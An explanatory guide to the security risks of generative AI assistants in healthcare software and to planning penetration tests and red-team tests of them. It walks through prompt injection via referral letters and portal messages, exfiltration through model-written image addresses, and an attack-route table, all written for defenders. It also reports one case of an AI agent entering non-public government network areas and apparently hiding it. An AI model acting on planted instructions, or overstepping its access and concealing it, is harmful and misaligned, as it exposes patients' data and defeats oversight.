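# Security risks of generative AI features in healthcare software and how to test for them

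## How generative AI features in healthcare software work and where they are exposed

A generative AI feature is a software function whose output comes from a large language model (LLM) or a similar model. An LLM is trained on text and produces an answer from all the text it receives at that moment. In healthcare, most of these features are built into or work alongside the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a provider keeps patient records and orders. They draft visit notes, summarise charts, suggest replies to patients and, increasingly, prepare orders. All of these tasks involve protected health information (PHI), which in US law means identifiable health data covered by the privacy statute HIPAA and in looser use means patient data generally. Many of these features also take in text from people outside the hospital, which creates much of their exposure to attack.

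### Kinds of feature and how common they are

The most widespread generative AI feature is the ambient scribe. With consent, it records the conversation between patient and clinician and drafts a formatted note, which the clinician reviews, edits and signs. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's rollout, gives this as the standard pattern. Chart summarisers condense a long record for a nurse taking over a shift or a ward receiving a transfer. Reply drafters propose answers to messages sent through the patient portal (the website or app where patients see their records). Patient chatbots answer patients directly. Coding tools propose billing codes from the chart, and prior-authorisation tools write the request an insurer requires before agreeing to pay for a treatment.

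Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed the American Hospital Association's 2025 technology survey in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, which provides the best current figures for the United States. Of 2,203 non-federal acute care hospitals, weighted to represent the country, 77% used generative AI in some form. The table gives their reported shares for each use. The last column, which is not from the survey, lists the inputs each kind of tool typically needs.

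| Use | US hospitals, 2025 | Text the model typically works from |
|---|---|---|
| Visit notes from recordings | 73% | Whatever anyone says in the room |
| Billing codes | 45% | The chart |
| Portal messages | 42% | The patient's message and the chart |
| Discharge summaries for patients | 34% | The chart |
| Summaries for nursing handoff | 33% | The chart |
| Patient-facing chatbot | 32% | The patient's typing, sometimes the chart |
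| Prior authorisations | 30% | The chart and the insurer's criteria |
| Summaries for transfer of care | 26% | The chart, including records from elsewhere |

Richwine and colleagues describe the 77% as more than double the 2024 rate, which slightly overstates the growth. The 2024 figure, 31.5%, comes from *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) and counts only generative AI integrated with the EHR. The comparable 2025 figure is 61%, still nearly double in one year. The survey closed in October 2025, so present use is probably higher.

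Estimates for Britain are much rougher. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of 598 general practitioners used scribes. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 1,003 general practitioners in August 2025, put the share at 14%. Use may have grown quickly, or one sample may have over-represented enthusiasts, but we can't tell which from these two figures alone.

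Among hospitals that use AI for portal messages, 77% get it solely from their EHR developer, while 83% of those that use patient chatbots get them solely from other sources. A hospital may therefore have one assistant that inherits the EHR's logins and permissions and another that needs its own connection to patient data. Its testers may have to take questions about each to a different company.

The survey has no category for agents, which are LLM systems that can call tools, such as a record search or an order queue, and choose their next step based on the results. Hospitals are starting to get agents from the same vendors. Epic, whose EHR 53% of the surveyed hospitals use, has a charting tool that drafts notes and queues up orders, and a platform on which customers build their own agents (TechTarget, *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*). Its patient chatbot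 also has agent functions (TechTarget, *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients*). In October 2026, Epic gave its agents the ability to look up information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*).

### An example assistant

Juniper, a fictional assistant at a fictional clinic, is the worked example throughout. It summarises a patient's chart, reads scanned referral letters and portal messages, and drafts replies to patients. It can also queue a medication refill for a clinician to sign, but it cannot sign anything itself.

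In a typical case, a new patient writes through the portal that her blood pressure tablets are running out and asks whether she should stay on the dose her previous practice gave her. Her chart contains a scanned referral letter from that practice. Her clinician opens the chart and asks Juniper to summarise the history, draft a reply and prepare the refill.

### One request, step by step

When a clinician signs in to the EHR and opens Juniper from inside a patient's chart, Juniper's server receives the identities of the clinician and the patient. A tester first wants to know whether the server checks both for itself. An early version of Scout, a real assistant at Duke University's health system that answers questions about a single patient's record, lacked an independent check of this kind. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao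 and colleagues, 2026) reports that this standalone version relied on the EHR to decide who could see which patient and did not enforce access to each record itself. Duke's security reviewers flagged the problem, and the developers resolved it before the wide release of Scout, which 2,635 people used over eleven months. An assistant for patients should see only what the patient's own account already shows. One Indiana health system describes its chatbot this way in Becker's Hospital Review's *Community Health Network launches Epic’s Emmie in MyChart*, but this is the operator's claim and a tester would check it.

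Juniper next retrieves the medication list, recent notes, the patient's message and the referral letter, which text-recognition software has converted from an image into words. Adding retrieved documents or records to the model's input before it answers is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Usually, software converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the passages closest in meaning to the question. *EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025), a study at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo, points out that this method suits free-text notes better than laboratory values, because the conversion often loses magnitudes and units. Products can combine this method with ordinary database look-ups. Retrieval is also one of the places where data poisoning can take effect. Data poisoning means altering training data or a reference collection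 so that the model later gives wrong or attacker-chosen answers.

Juniper then assembles the context window, meaning all the text the model receives for one answer. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions (such as "summarise only from the record" or "never promise a diagnosis"), comes first, followed by the clinician's request, the retrieved documents and, later, the results of any tools. *Clinical Assistant for Remote Engagement Link (CARE-link)* (2026) describes a diabetes record system that takes in patients' WhatsApp messages. Its software inserts patient data from the database into a prompt template and uses chat logs as the model's memory in later sessions, so a sentence that a patient sends today can be in the window next month. Scout, by contrast, kept no memory between tasks. The median Scout task used 0.39 million tokens (words or pieces of words) among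 ordinary users and 0.63 million among the heaviest fifth, which is more text than any clinician will read to check what was in it.

The model often runs outside the hospital. At Keio, requests went through an in-hospital proxy and a private network connection to GPT-4.1 on Microsoft's cloud, under a contract that barred using the data for training. PHI therefore leaves the hospital with every request, so the contract and the connection also need examining.

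The model returns text, some of which appears on the clinician's screen as the summary and draft reply. Scout attaches a citation to each claim so that the reader can open the source note, which makes checking quicker, though someone still has to do it. The rest of the output may be a tool call, which is a structured request for software to do something. In the loop Masayoshi and colleagues describe, the program gives the model a list of available tools, the model picks one and fills in the details, ordinary code runs it against the hospital's data, and the result goes back into the context window for the next round. In Juniper's case the details are patient, drug, dose and quantity, and the refill lands in the clinician's queue. The model has no direct access to the order system, but it writes the values. If the code behind the tool accepts any patient identifier it receives, the model's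 output determines whose record changes.

In the Keio tests, the model chose the right tool every time but made mistakes in the details it filled in and in how it interpreted the results. That is encouraging, but the study covered eight patients and tools that only looked up information or did a calculation, so it provides little evidence about tools that write to the record.

The last step is logging. Ideally, the log records the user, the patient, the full input, the tool calls and the answer. Duke's reviewers asked for audit logs that could be verified independently of the application, and the developers began sending prompts and responses to a separate log system set aside for PHI. Such a log lets a hospital reconstruct an attack, but it is also another copy of patient data to protect.

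### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem in databases, called SQL injection. Most business software queries its database in a language called SQL. Suppose a clinic's search page builds its query by pasting whatever the user types into the middle of a command. A user who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can change the command and read or alter the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command first, with a blank where the surname goes, and supplies the surname separately. The command is already fixed when the surname arrives, so nothing in the surname can become a command.

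An LLM has no such separate slot for data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that a model only predicts the next token from the tokens before it. The system prompt, the clinician's request and the scanned letter all reach it as tokens in the same sequence. Developers can mark where the letter begins and ends, and train the model to favour their instructions. These measures make an attack harder, but the model still has no built-in separation between instructions and data. David C thinks it very possible that nothing will ever stop prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries stop SQL injection. His argument is based on how current models work and doesn't prove that all future ones will have the same weakness, but anyone buying or testing a product today is right to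 start by assuming that prompt injection can't be fully prevented.

This exposes the software to prompt injection, in which text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct if the user types the text, and indirect if it arrives in a document or other data. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems. Until then, most people had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues argued that once an application retrieves outside text, processing that text is comparable to running a stranger's program.

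The attack routes that Greshake and colleagues list apply to Juniper with little change. An attacker can leave text where retrieval will later find it, such as in a referral letter that sits in the chart for months. They can also send it directly as a portal message or trick a clinician into pasting it. They can hide the text as well, since Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on a web page affected the model even when the user could not see them. None of these routes requires an EHR account, and an attacker can use a referral letter without being a patient.

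David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges manages to steer. Juniper closely fits this description because it reads a stranger's letter while working with the clinician's access. The damage a successful injection can do therefore depends mostly on what the surrounding software lets Juniper fetch and queue, and much less on how cleverly the attacker writes.

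The missing boundary also changes the form of test results. A given SQL query is either open to injection or not, but a model's output can vary between runs, even without an attacker. When Masayoshi and colleagues repeated each request ten times, the model returned one patient's white cell count correctly only five times. Testers therefore repeat an attack and report its attack success rate, the share of attempts that reached the attack's stated goal.

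### Errors, weaknesses and attackers' own AI

Suppose a refill appears in the clinician's queue at four times the patient's real dose. The clinician can't tell the cause from the entry alone. The model may have misread the referral letter, an ordinary model error. Someone may have planted an instruction in the letter that Juniper's software let the model act on, which is a security weakness in the product. Or a criminal may have used their own chatbot to write a convincing email, stolen the clinician's password and entered the refill by hand, which is an attacker's own use of AI and doesn't involve Juniper.

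Ordinary errors are common. Of the 141 scribe users in *Ambient AI in primary care*, 32% saw errors often or always. Some are fabrications, known as hallucinations. In one Keio run, the antibiotic data were unavailable, and the model reported that the patient had been given two drugs that came from the formatting examples in its prompt. No attack was involved, but the error shows that a model can confuse text from one part of its context window with text from another. Duke's clinicians found that Scout had added up doses wrongly from narrative descriptions. The output was plausible enough that only reviewers who knew the documentation conventions could spot the error. The fix was to have Scout copy medication text word for word and do no dose arithmetic.

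A fault is a weakness rather than an error if somebody can cause it on purpose. Duke's security reviewers found that substituting unusual characters could expose more of Scout's system prompt than its developers intended. That is a weakness, however accurate Scout's summaries are. Scout also had a rare fault in which a retrieval step could fail partway and leave the model to answer without evidence. That is an error while it happens only by chance, but it would become a weakness if an outsider found a way to trigger it.

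The preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile from NIST, the US standards agency, treats securing AI systems and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as separate focus areas, with AI-assisted defence as a third. The first two overlap, since an attacker could well use a model to write the text hidden in the referral letter. But they call for different work, so a test of Juniper will not show how well the clinic's staff resist phishing.

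The threat model determines which of these a test covers. It is a written account of what needs protecting, who might attack it, how, and with what effect. For Juniper, one entry might describe an outsider who sends a referral letter to get a wrong refill queued for signature. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, with a defined scope and a report of findings. Red teaming is authorised adversarial testing that looks for technical break-ins and also for harmful behaviour, such as a reply that gives a patient dangerous advice. Both can use canary records, which are synthetic patient records that each contain a unique marker. If a marker appears anywhere outside its own record, data has leaked. For example, if one invented patient's marker appears in Juniper's summary of another, the tester knows the model didn't make it up.

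## Why healthcare security teams rank generative AI among their top concerns

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, healthcare security staff ranked generative AI at or near the top of their concerns. Companies that sell security products or testing paid for most of these surveys, and the most quoted figures mix answers to different questions. The concern still has a sound technical basis in prompt injection, but official breach counts do little to show whether such attacks have harmed anyone yet.

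### What the surveys asked

The best-known figures come from Cobalt, a US company that sells penetration tests. *Healthcare Industry Takes 8 Months to Resolve Half of Serious Vulnerabilities* (2025), the press release for Cobalt's 2025 healthcare report, lists generative AI (71%) and third-party software (68%) as the top risks cited by healthcare leaders. Those two percentages answer different questions, and the HIPAA Journal's *Healthcare Industry Good at Preventing Serious Vulnerabilities but Lags in Remediation* gives the results for both. Respondents named generative AI (71%), third-party software (48%) and exploited vulnerabilities (40%) as their biggest security concerns. They named third-party software (68%), AI-enabled features (45%) and phishing or malware (32%) as the top attack vectors, the routes attackers use to get in.

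The 45% is the more relevant figure for anyone buying or testing a product like Juniper, because "generative AI" as a general concern could mean features in products, staff pasting records into a public chatbot, or criminals writing better phishing emails. Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025), which covers all industries, reports that 72% ranked "AI attacks" as their number one concern, ahead of third-party software and exploited vulnerabilities. The answer options in the two releases are so similar that the 71% and the 72% probably come from the same question. If they do, some of the 71% had attackers' AI in mind, and healthcare respondents were about as worried as respondents across all industries.

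For the healthcare report, the survey firm Emerald Research questioned 500 security leaders and practitioners at organisations with 500 to 10,000 employees. The release doesn't include the number who worked in healthcare, so readers can't calculate a sampling error for the 71%.

Cobalt's 2026 survey is clearer on both points. It had 455 respondents, 95 of them in healthcare, and Cobalt's *State of Pentesting in the Healthcare Industry* reports what those 95 feared in their AI applications:

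- leakage of sensitive data, 80%
- prompt injection, 67%
- adversarial manipulation of the output, 51%
- unauthorised access to the model's programming interface, 46%
- model bias, as a legal or reputational risk, 17%

Another 43% planned to run penetration tests of AI but had not started, and only 11% hosted their own models. A third felt well equipped to deal with AI security.

Akamai sells protection for web applications and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data or actions from another. Juniper's tools would use APIs to fetch a chart or queue a refill. Akamai's *API Security Impact Study* (2026) surveyed 1,840 security professionals in ten countries, including 305 in healthcare and life sciences. Akamai reports in its healthcare summary that securing AI technologies against attack is the top cybersecurity priority for 40% of healthcare organisations.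 The figure for all industries was 38%, so here too healthcare differs little from other sectors.

Akamai's healthcare respondents ranked prompt injection as their top concern about AI-linked APIs, while Cobalt's ranked data leakage first. The two surveys offered different lists of options. The difference in rankings matters little to a tester, because prompt injection is an attack method that can cause data leakage, and a single test often covers both.

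*Health system size impacts AI privacy and security concerns* (2026), from the information and software company Wolters Kluwer, describes an online survey in December 2025 that asked 256 providers and 262 administrators to rank the risks of AI tools. Patient safety came first. Nearly 30% ranked data breaches first or second, and 57% did at health systems with more than 25,000 employees. The respondents run hospitals and treat patients, and most don't do security work, so it's unsurprising that they worry more about patient safety than data breaches. Wolters Kluwer doesn't sell testing, but it has an interest of its own because the survey was about unapproved AI tools and the company sells hospitals an approved one.

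### How far to trust the surveys

A sponsor can shape a survey without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions, the possible answers and the results to publicise. On its healthcare page, Cobalt cites the 43% who are only planning AI tests, then advises scheduling a first one now. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm that analyses Cobalt's data, describes the 2026 survey as double-blind. That should discourage respondents from saying what the sponsor wants to hear, but it doesn't affect which questions Cobalt asked.

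Respondents to Akamai's survey ranked securing APIs second to last among their security priorities for the coming year, at 21%. Akamai sells API security and is unlikely to have wanted this result, which is some reason to believe the rest of its findings.

Cobalt's healthcare sample is small enough for chance to affect the results. If Emerald Research had drawn the 95 people at random, the 95% margin of error on a share *p* would be 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/95), or about 10 points for a share near one half. The range would be 72% to 88% for data leakage and 58% to 76% for prompt injection. Most healthcare security teams therefore worry about leakage even at the bottom of the range, but it is less certain that more of them worry about leakage than about prompt injection. Cobalt's claims that healthcare is the highest or lowest "of any sector" are even less certain, because the other 360 respondents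 were spread over all the remaining sectors.

Those margins of error assume random sampling, which a survey of security professionals who chose to respond can't provide. Cobalt's page also doesn't define "healthcare", so the sample may include both hospitals that buy AI assistants and companies that build them, which would have different reasons to worry.

### What Cobalt's penetration tests found

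Test results are better evidence of weakness than opinions because testers have to find actual faults. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 Cobalt tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Testers rated 32% of findings in AI and LLM products as high-risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Customers had resolved 38% of the high-risk AI findings, the lowest rate for any type of test. These figures are not specific to healthcare, whose products may do better or worse.

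The previous year's edition, Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025), also put the AI share at 32%, compared with 13% overall, and found that only 21% of the serious AI findings were resolved. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between AI and other software as consistent over two consecutive years. But the two editions draw on overlapping sets of tests, so the second only partly confirms the first.

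The 32% could be too high or too low because Cobalt's customers choose what to have tested. They may submit the AI products that worry them most, or a new assistant may be getting its first test while an older web application is getting its fifth. Either would make AI look worse than it is. But organisations that pay for AI tests are probably more careful than those that don't, so untested products could be in a worse state.

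The high-risk share can also mislead. It is a share of findings, although Cobalt's 2025 release on all industries described it as a share of tests. Suppose testers find two severe faults and twenty minor ones in a web application, and two severe faults and four minor ones in an AI assistant. The high-risk share is 9% for the web application and 33% for the assistant. A tester who reports fewer trivial problems in AI products will raise their high-risk share without finding anything worse. The ratings also depend on judgement, and testers have had less practice rating prompt injection than SQL injection.

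The low rate of fixes has at least two plausible causes. In *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, attributes it largely to problems in the models themselves, which security staff often can't fix directly. That is true of prompt injection, at least. AI tests are also likely to be more recent than the average test in a five-year collection, so customers have had less time to fix the problems those tests found. The rise from 21% to 38% could reflect better practice, customers fixing older findings, or both.

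### Why healthcare's repair times seem to have improved so much

Cobalt's reports differ widely on how quickly healthcare organisations fix faults of all kinds. The half-life, which is the time they take to resolve half of the findings, with open ones counted in the total, was 244 days in the 2025 report and 55 days in the 2026 one. Healthcare moved from 11th of 13 industries to the middle of the list.

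| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Period of test data | Ten years | Five years |
| Findings counted | "Serious" | "High-risk" |
| Share of all healthcare findings | 13.3% | 9% |
| Share of these resolved | 57.4% | 86% |
| Time to fix, where fixed | 58 days (median) | 37 days (mean) |
| Half-life | 244 days | 55 days |

Cobalt doesn't mention the earlier figure on its 2026 page, so any explanation is inference. Real improvement is unlikely to account for most of the change, because the new edition probably adds only about a year of tests. Dropping the oldest years matters more. Cyentia Institute calculated that the median time to resolve a serious finding across all industries fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 days in 2024, and a ten-year collection still includes the slow early years.

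The definitions may also have changed. The 2025 edition counts "serious" findings, meaning high and very high risk, while the 2026 edition uses the label "high-risk". The 86% in the 2026 column also calls for caution, because Cyentia Institute gives the same figure for the typical organisation across all industries. If the 2026 analysis describes a typical organisation and the 2025 analysis pooled every finding, a few hospitals with enormous backlogs would lower the older result but barely affect the newer one.

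The half-life is also very sensitive to the share of findings that anyone ever fixes. Take 100 serious findings. If customers eventually resolve 57, the halfway mark comes at the 50th fix, when nearly nine-tenths of all the fixing is over and only the slowest cases remain. If they eventually resolve 86, the 50th fix comes little more than halfway through. So the half-life can shrink a great deal even if each team works at the same speed as before. (Cyentia's survival analysis also allows for findings too recent to have been fixed, but the effect is the same.)

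Buyers shouldn't read 244 and 55 as a before-and-after comparison, and neither figure is specific to AI. A vendor's record of closing findings on its own product would be far more useful.

### Recorded harm

At a conference in early September 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services said healthcare organisations had reported 338 large breaches so far that year, each affecting more than 500 people, according to a law firm's account in National Law Review (2026). The organisations classed 313 of the breaches (92.6%) as a "Hacking/IT Incident". For 236 of those 313, they listed the location of the data as "Network Server".

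Neither label identifies which software the intruder got in through. Stealing records from an AI assistant through prompt injection could produce the same entry as breaking into an unpatched server. The counts therefore can't show whether AI features caused many breaches or none. A manipulated refill might not be counted at all, since an attacker can change an order without taking any data.

In Cobalt's 2026 survey of all industries, one in five organisations reported an LLM security incident in the past year, while 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer. The release doesn't define an incident, so the figure may include employees pasting confidential files into a chatbot as well as real attacks.

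Akamai's healthcare summary says that attacks on APIs linked to AI account for 41% of reported incidents, but the figure is almost certainly the share of organisations that reported such an attack, among those that had suffered some API incident. In the full study, Akamai put the question only to those organisations and let them name several types of incident. Across all industries, 42% named attacks on AI-linked APIs and 37% named missing or weak access controls, and the percentages for all types add up to far more than 100%. An attack on an API that an assistant uses also need not involve the model, and Akamai concedes that many companies find it hard to know which of their APIs are connected to AI applications.

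Health organisations still report being hit most often by older kinds of attack. In a survey by the consulting firm EY and KLAS Research, a healthcare research company, the top three threats were phishing, third-party breaches and malware.

Named cases are more informative than these percentages because they show what went wrong. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes two. In Ontario in 2024, an Otter meeting assistant joined a hospital physicians' meeting through a recurring calendar invitation and transcribed discussions about seven patients. It then emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital. The AI tool disclosed patient data without anyone attacking it.

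The other case dates from the summer of 2026. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending in Australia got into non-public parts of a government network that held information on the country's universal health programme. It also appeared to try to hide what it had done. The agent was the intruder here, so the case does not involve an attack on an AI feature.

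Neither case involved an outsider stealing records or changing an order through a feature like Juniper. The stronger evidence for that risk comes from what testers can make such products do. A small number of recorded incidents would be weak reassurance, because many hospitals adopted these features only recently and attackers have had little time to learn how they work.

### Why the same weakness matters more in healthcare

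The surveys suggest that healthcare security teams worry about AI roughly as much as teams in other industries. However, they have more to lose when an assistant fails and less control over how it works.

Healthcare data is unusually sensitive, and a leaked diagnosis can't be replaced the way a stolen bank card can. Wolters Kluwer cites an IBM estimate that the average healthcare breach costs over $7.4 million. Many organisations also don't know where their data goes. In Akamai's survey, 76% of healthcare respondents claimed to have a full inventory of their APIs, but only 20% had one and knew which of the APIs return sensitive data. Without that knowledge, a security team can't easily tell what data a hijacked AI assistant could reach.

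Hospitals also have to read text from outsiders. A company can restrict its internal assistant to documents written by its own staff, but Juniper's clinic has to handle referral letters from other practices and messages from its patients. Filters might remove some hostile text, but they would have to let through odd formatting, poor scans and patients' descriptions of alarming symptoms.

A successful attack can then affect treatment. Half of Cobalt's healthcare respondents named adversarial manipulation of the output as a top concern, and in a clinic that could mean an allergy missing from a summary or a refill at the wrong dose. Juniper's clinician still has to sign the refill, but this safeguard works only if she checks the dose against something other than Juniper's summary, because the same poisoned letter could have altered both the refill and the summary.

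Finally, most healthcare organisations depend on other companies for the model, the product or both. Only 11% of Cobalt's healthcare respondents hosted their own models. The AHA (2025), the trade association of US hospitals, says that over 80% of stolen health records came from vendors, insurers and other organisations outside hospitals. The association has an interest in saying so, and a few huge breaches, such as the one at the payments company Change Healthcare, account for a large share of the records. Still, the figure shows that other organisations already hold a lot of patient data that hospitals' own defences don't protect.

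Because of this dependence, security chiefs often can't change the model, see the system prompt or inspect the vendor's tool code. Yet in Cobalt's survey, 79% of healthcare respondents said the chief information security officer would be blamed for an AI incident, while 45% named the data or AI team and 39% named engineering. Testing is one of the few ways to find out what the product does before an attacker does. Contracts and access limits also help, even when a test finds nothing.

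### AI worries that a product test does not cover

Some of the concern in these surveys is unrelated to faults in a product like Juniper. The most common example is shadow AI, the use by staff of AI tools that the organisation never approved. In a survey of 250 health security and AI officials commissioned by the digital security company Imprivata, 72% of health industry leaders said AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval, Bettelheim reports. Cobalt's *Pulse Report* calls shadow AI the leading cause of AI security incidents. The Ontario disclosure, in which the assistant came in through a calendar invitation, shows how easily a tool can bypass the people meant to approve it. A hospital deals with shadow AI through staff rules, approved alternatives and monitoring. Even a perfect result on Juniper's penetration test would not show what clinicians paste into a chatbot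 on their phones.

ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, includes chatbots in its ranking of health technology hazards. The ranking is about safety, though people sometimes cite it alongside the security surveys. A chatbot that confidently gives bad advice counts as a hazard even if no one could break into the software.

A third concern, which has grown during 2026, is attackers' own use of AI. In August, the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit standards organisation, convened nearly 100 health system, insurance and industry leaders to prepare guidance on it by the end of the year. *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the coalition was responding to the release that spring of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which it said had "fundamentally changed" the threat to healthcare. Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic’s Mythos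 could amplify healthcare cyberattacks* describes a related warning that attackers with such models could exploit software flaws much sooner after they are discovered. Hospitals would then have to patch faster.

Respondents to Akamai's study ranked securing their AI technologies as their top priority and defending against attackers who use AI as their second. Even a clinic with no AI features has to prepare for attackers who use AI to find vulnerabilities in systems such as its email server.

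## Planning the test, from system map to legal duties

A test plan for a generative AI feature starts with a map of the text the model reads, the records it can reach and the actions its output can trigger. The planner uses the map to build a threat table, works out who can test each part, checks the legal duties and agrees on written rules with everyone whose systems the test will involve. A team that skips the map can spend its whole budget on the chat box and never test the scanner that feeds in referral letters.

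### Mapping what the assistant reads, reaches and does

The planner first lists every source of text that can end up in the context window, and notes who can put text there. For Juniper the list looks like this:

- **System prompt:** the vendor's developers, and clinic administrators if the product allows local settings
- **Typed requests:** any member of staff with a login
- **Portal messages:** any patient, and anyone who has got into a patient's account
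- **Scanned referral letters:** anyone who can send the clinic a letter
- **Chart notes and medication lists:** clinic staff, and other providers whose records the EHR imports
- **Reference documents, such as a dosing guide:** whoever maintains the collection
- **Tool results:** whichever system answers the call

Planners tend to miss Juniper's own output and short free-text fields, such as the reason a patient types when booking an appointment. If a clinician saves one of Juniper's summaries to the chart, Juniper receives it as a chart note the next time someone asks a question. An instruction that passed from a letter into a summary could then keep working after someone deletes the letter.

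The main question about records is whose permissions Juniper uses to fetch them. Some products pass on the clinician's own login, so the EHR blocks anything that clinician couldn't open. Others use a service account, a login that belongs to the software and can often open every chart. In that case, only the vendor's code prevents a manipulated request from reaching the whole clinic's records, which is why Duke's reviewers wanted Scout to check access itself. The map should also include copies of patient text outside the EHR, such as the search index and the logs, because the EHR's access rules may not apply there.

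Outputs include the tools Juniper can call, such as the one that queues a refill, and anything that shows text to a person. Displayed text can send patient data out of the clinic without any tool call. If the reply screen displays images from the web, the clinician's browser will fetch an image from whatever address the model writes, and that address can contain chart data. For each output, the planner also notes who acts on it next. A refill, for example, goes to a clinician for signature and then to a pharmacy.

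The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its guidance for manufacturers is useful for checking the system map even when a product isn't a device. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends at least four kinds of diagram with explanatory text. The global view shows every internal and external connection, including cloud services. The update view traces software changes all the way to the device, including through technology the manufacturer doesn't control. Security use case views cover each function where a compromise could affect safety. The multi-patient harm view shows how one attack could hurt many people at once. FDA's example is networked bedside monitors all restarting together.

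For Juniper, that last view separates two similar-looking threats. A hostile referral letter sits in one patient's chart, while a hostile edit to the dosing guide or the system prompt could affect every patient whose clinician uses Juniper that day.

### Turning the map into a threat table

Each row of the threat table lists an input that an attacker can write to, a harmful effect that could result, and a test of whether the attack works. Juniper's table might start with these six rows.

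| Attacker | Route | Effect | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider posing as another practice | Scanned referral letter | Wrong refill in the queue, or an allergy missing from the summary | Scan a letter with a harmless planted instruction into a synthetic chart, then compare the queue and summary with the chart |
| Patient, or someone using a patient's account | Portal message | Draft reply contains another patient's data or dangerous advice | Send messages from one synthetic patient and look for another's canary marker |
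| Member of staff | Request typed into Juniper | Staff member reads charts their login should not open | Ask for a canary record from a low-privilege account, and check the server log as well as the answer |
| Outsider | Text that makes the model write a link or image address | Clinician's browser sends chart data to an outside server | Use an address the testers own and watch for requests to it |
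| Someone with editing rights, or a stolen editor's login | Shared dosing guide | Same wrong advice for many patients | Alter a test copy and compare answers before and after |
| Intruder at the vendor or its cloud host | Stored prompts and logs | Bulk theft of patient data | Vendor's own penetration test, plus a review of access rights and retention periods |

A single letter could alter both the refill and the summary used to check it, so testers should try to cause both effects listed in the first row during the same run.

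A clinic can't test everything, so the planner ranks the rows by how many people could use each route and how bad the effect would be. Anyone who can mail a letter can use the referral letter route. Editing the dosing guide requires a login, but a successful edit reaches far more patients. A small clinic could reasonably test those two routes first and rely on the vendor's report for the sixth row.

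The planner should also define a successful attack before anyone runs a test. For the first row, success could mean that the model proposes a wrong dose, that the wrong dose reaches the queue or that a clinician signs it. These definitions give very different success rates, and it's tempting to choose the one that makes the product look safest once the results are in. Regulators have not settled this. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that an FDA discussion paper on generative AI talks about performance standards without explaining how manufacturers should set the requirements behind them, and suggests that this question should have come first.

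### Who can test what

Three organisations usually stand behind a feature like Juniper, and each can test only part of it.

| Organisation | Can examine | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model, its training and the provider's own safety filters | Juniper's tools, the clinic's permissions and the charts |
| Software vendor | System prompt, retrieval, tool code and screens | The model's internals, and each clinic's local settings and connections |
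| Hospital or clinic | The installed product, its user accounts, connected data and staff workflow | The model's internals, and often the system prompt and tool code |

A model provider can measure how often its model follows planted instructions in general, but it can't know that one clinic has given Juniper a service account with access to every chart. The clinic can find that out in an afternoon but has no way to retrain the model. The vendor is in the best position to test the whole product, though it normally does so in its own environment, without the clinic's imported records or fax line.

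The model provider also shapes behaviour that the vendor may consider its own. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) says a third-party model may influence several things, including refusal behaviour, content policies, output formatting and version control. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that vendors often know little about the model's training data or architecture, so it is hard to tell whether an error comes from the model or from the product built on it. If Juniper follows instructions planted in a letter, the vendor can blame the model, and the model provider can blame the vendor for giving it too much access. The access is the part that can be reliably fixed, so the plan should name an owner for every row of the threat table before testing starts.

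In its discussion paper, the FDA considers letting model providers give it confidential details of their models in a file that device makers could refer to in their own applications. Filing would not authorise the model for any device use, and device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness themselves (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Because the file would be confidential, a hospital wouldn't learn much from it.

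### What to demand by contract

Where a hospital can't test, it has to rely on what the vendor will promise and show. FDA guidance describes what device makers should give the agency, and a hospital can ask for much of the same material, whether or not the product is a device. Useful terms include:

- the original report of the latest penetration test, with the testers' independence and expertise, the scope, duration, methods and results
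- a list of findings the vendor has not fixed, with reasons and planned dates
- the name and version of the model, who hosts it, how long they keep prompts and whether they may train on them
- notice before the vendor or provider changes the model, system prompt, filters or tools, with time to retest
- permission to test the installed product with synthetic patients, in an environment that matches the live one
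- access to logs of inputs, tool calls and answers
- a way to switch off individual tools without losing the whole product
- a deadline for reporting security incidents, including those at the model provider

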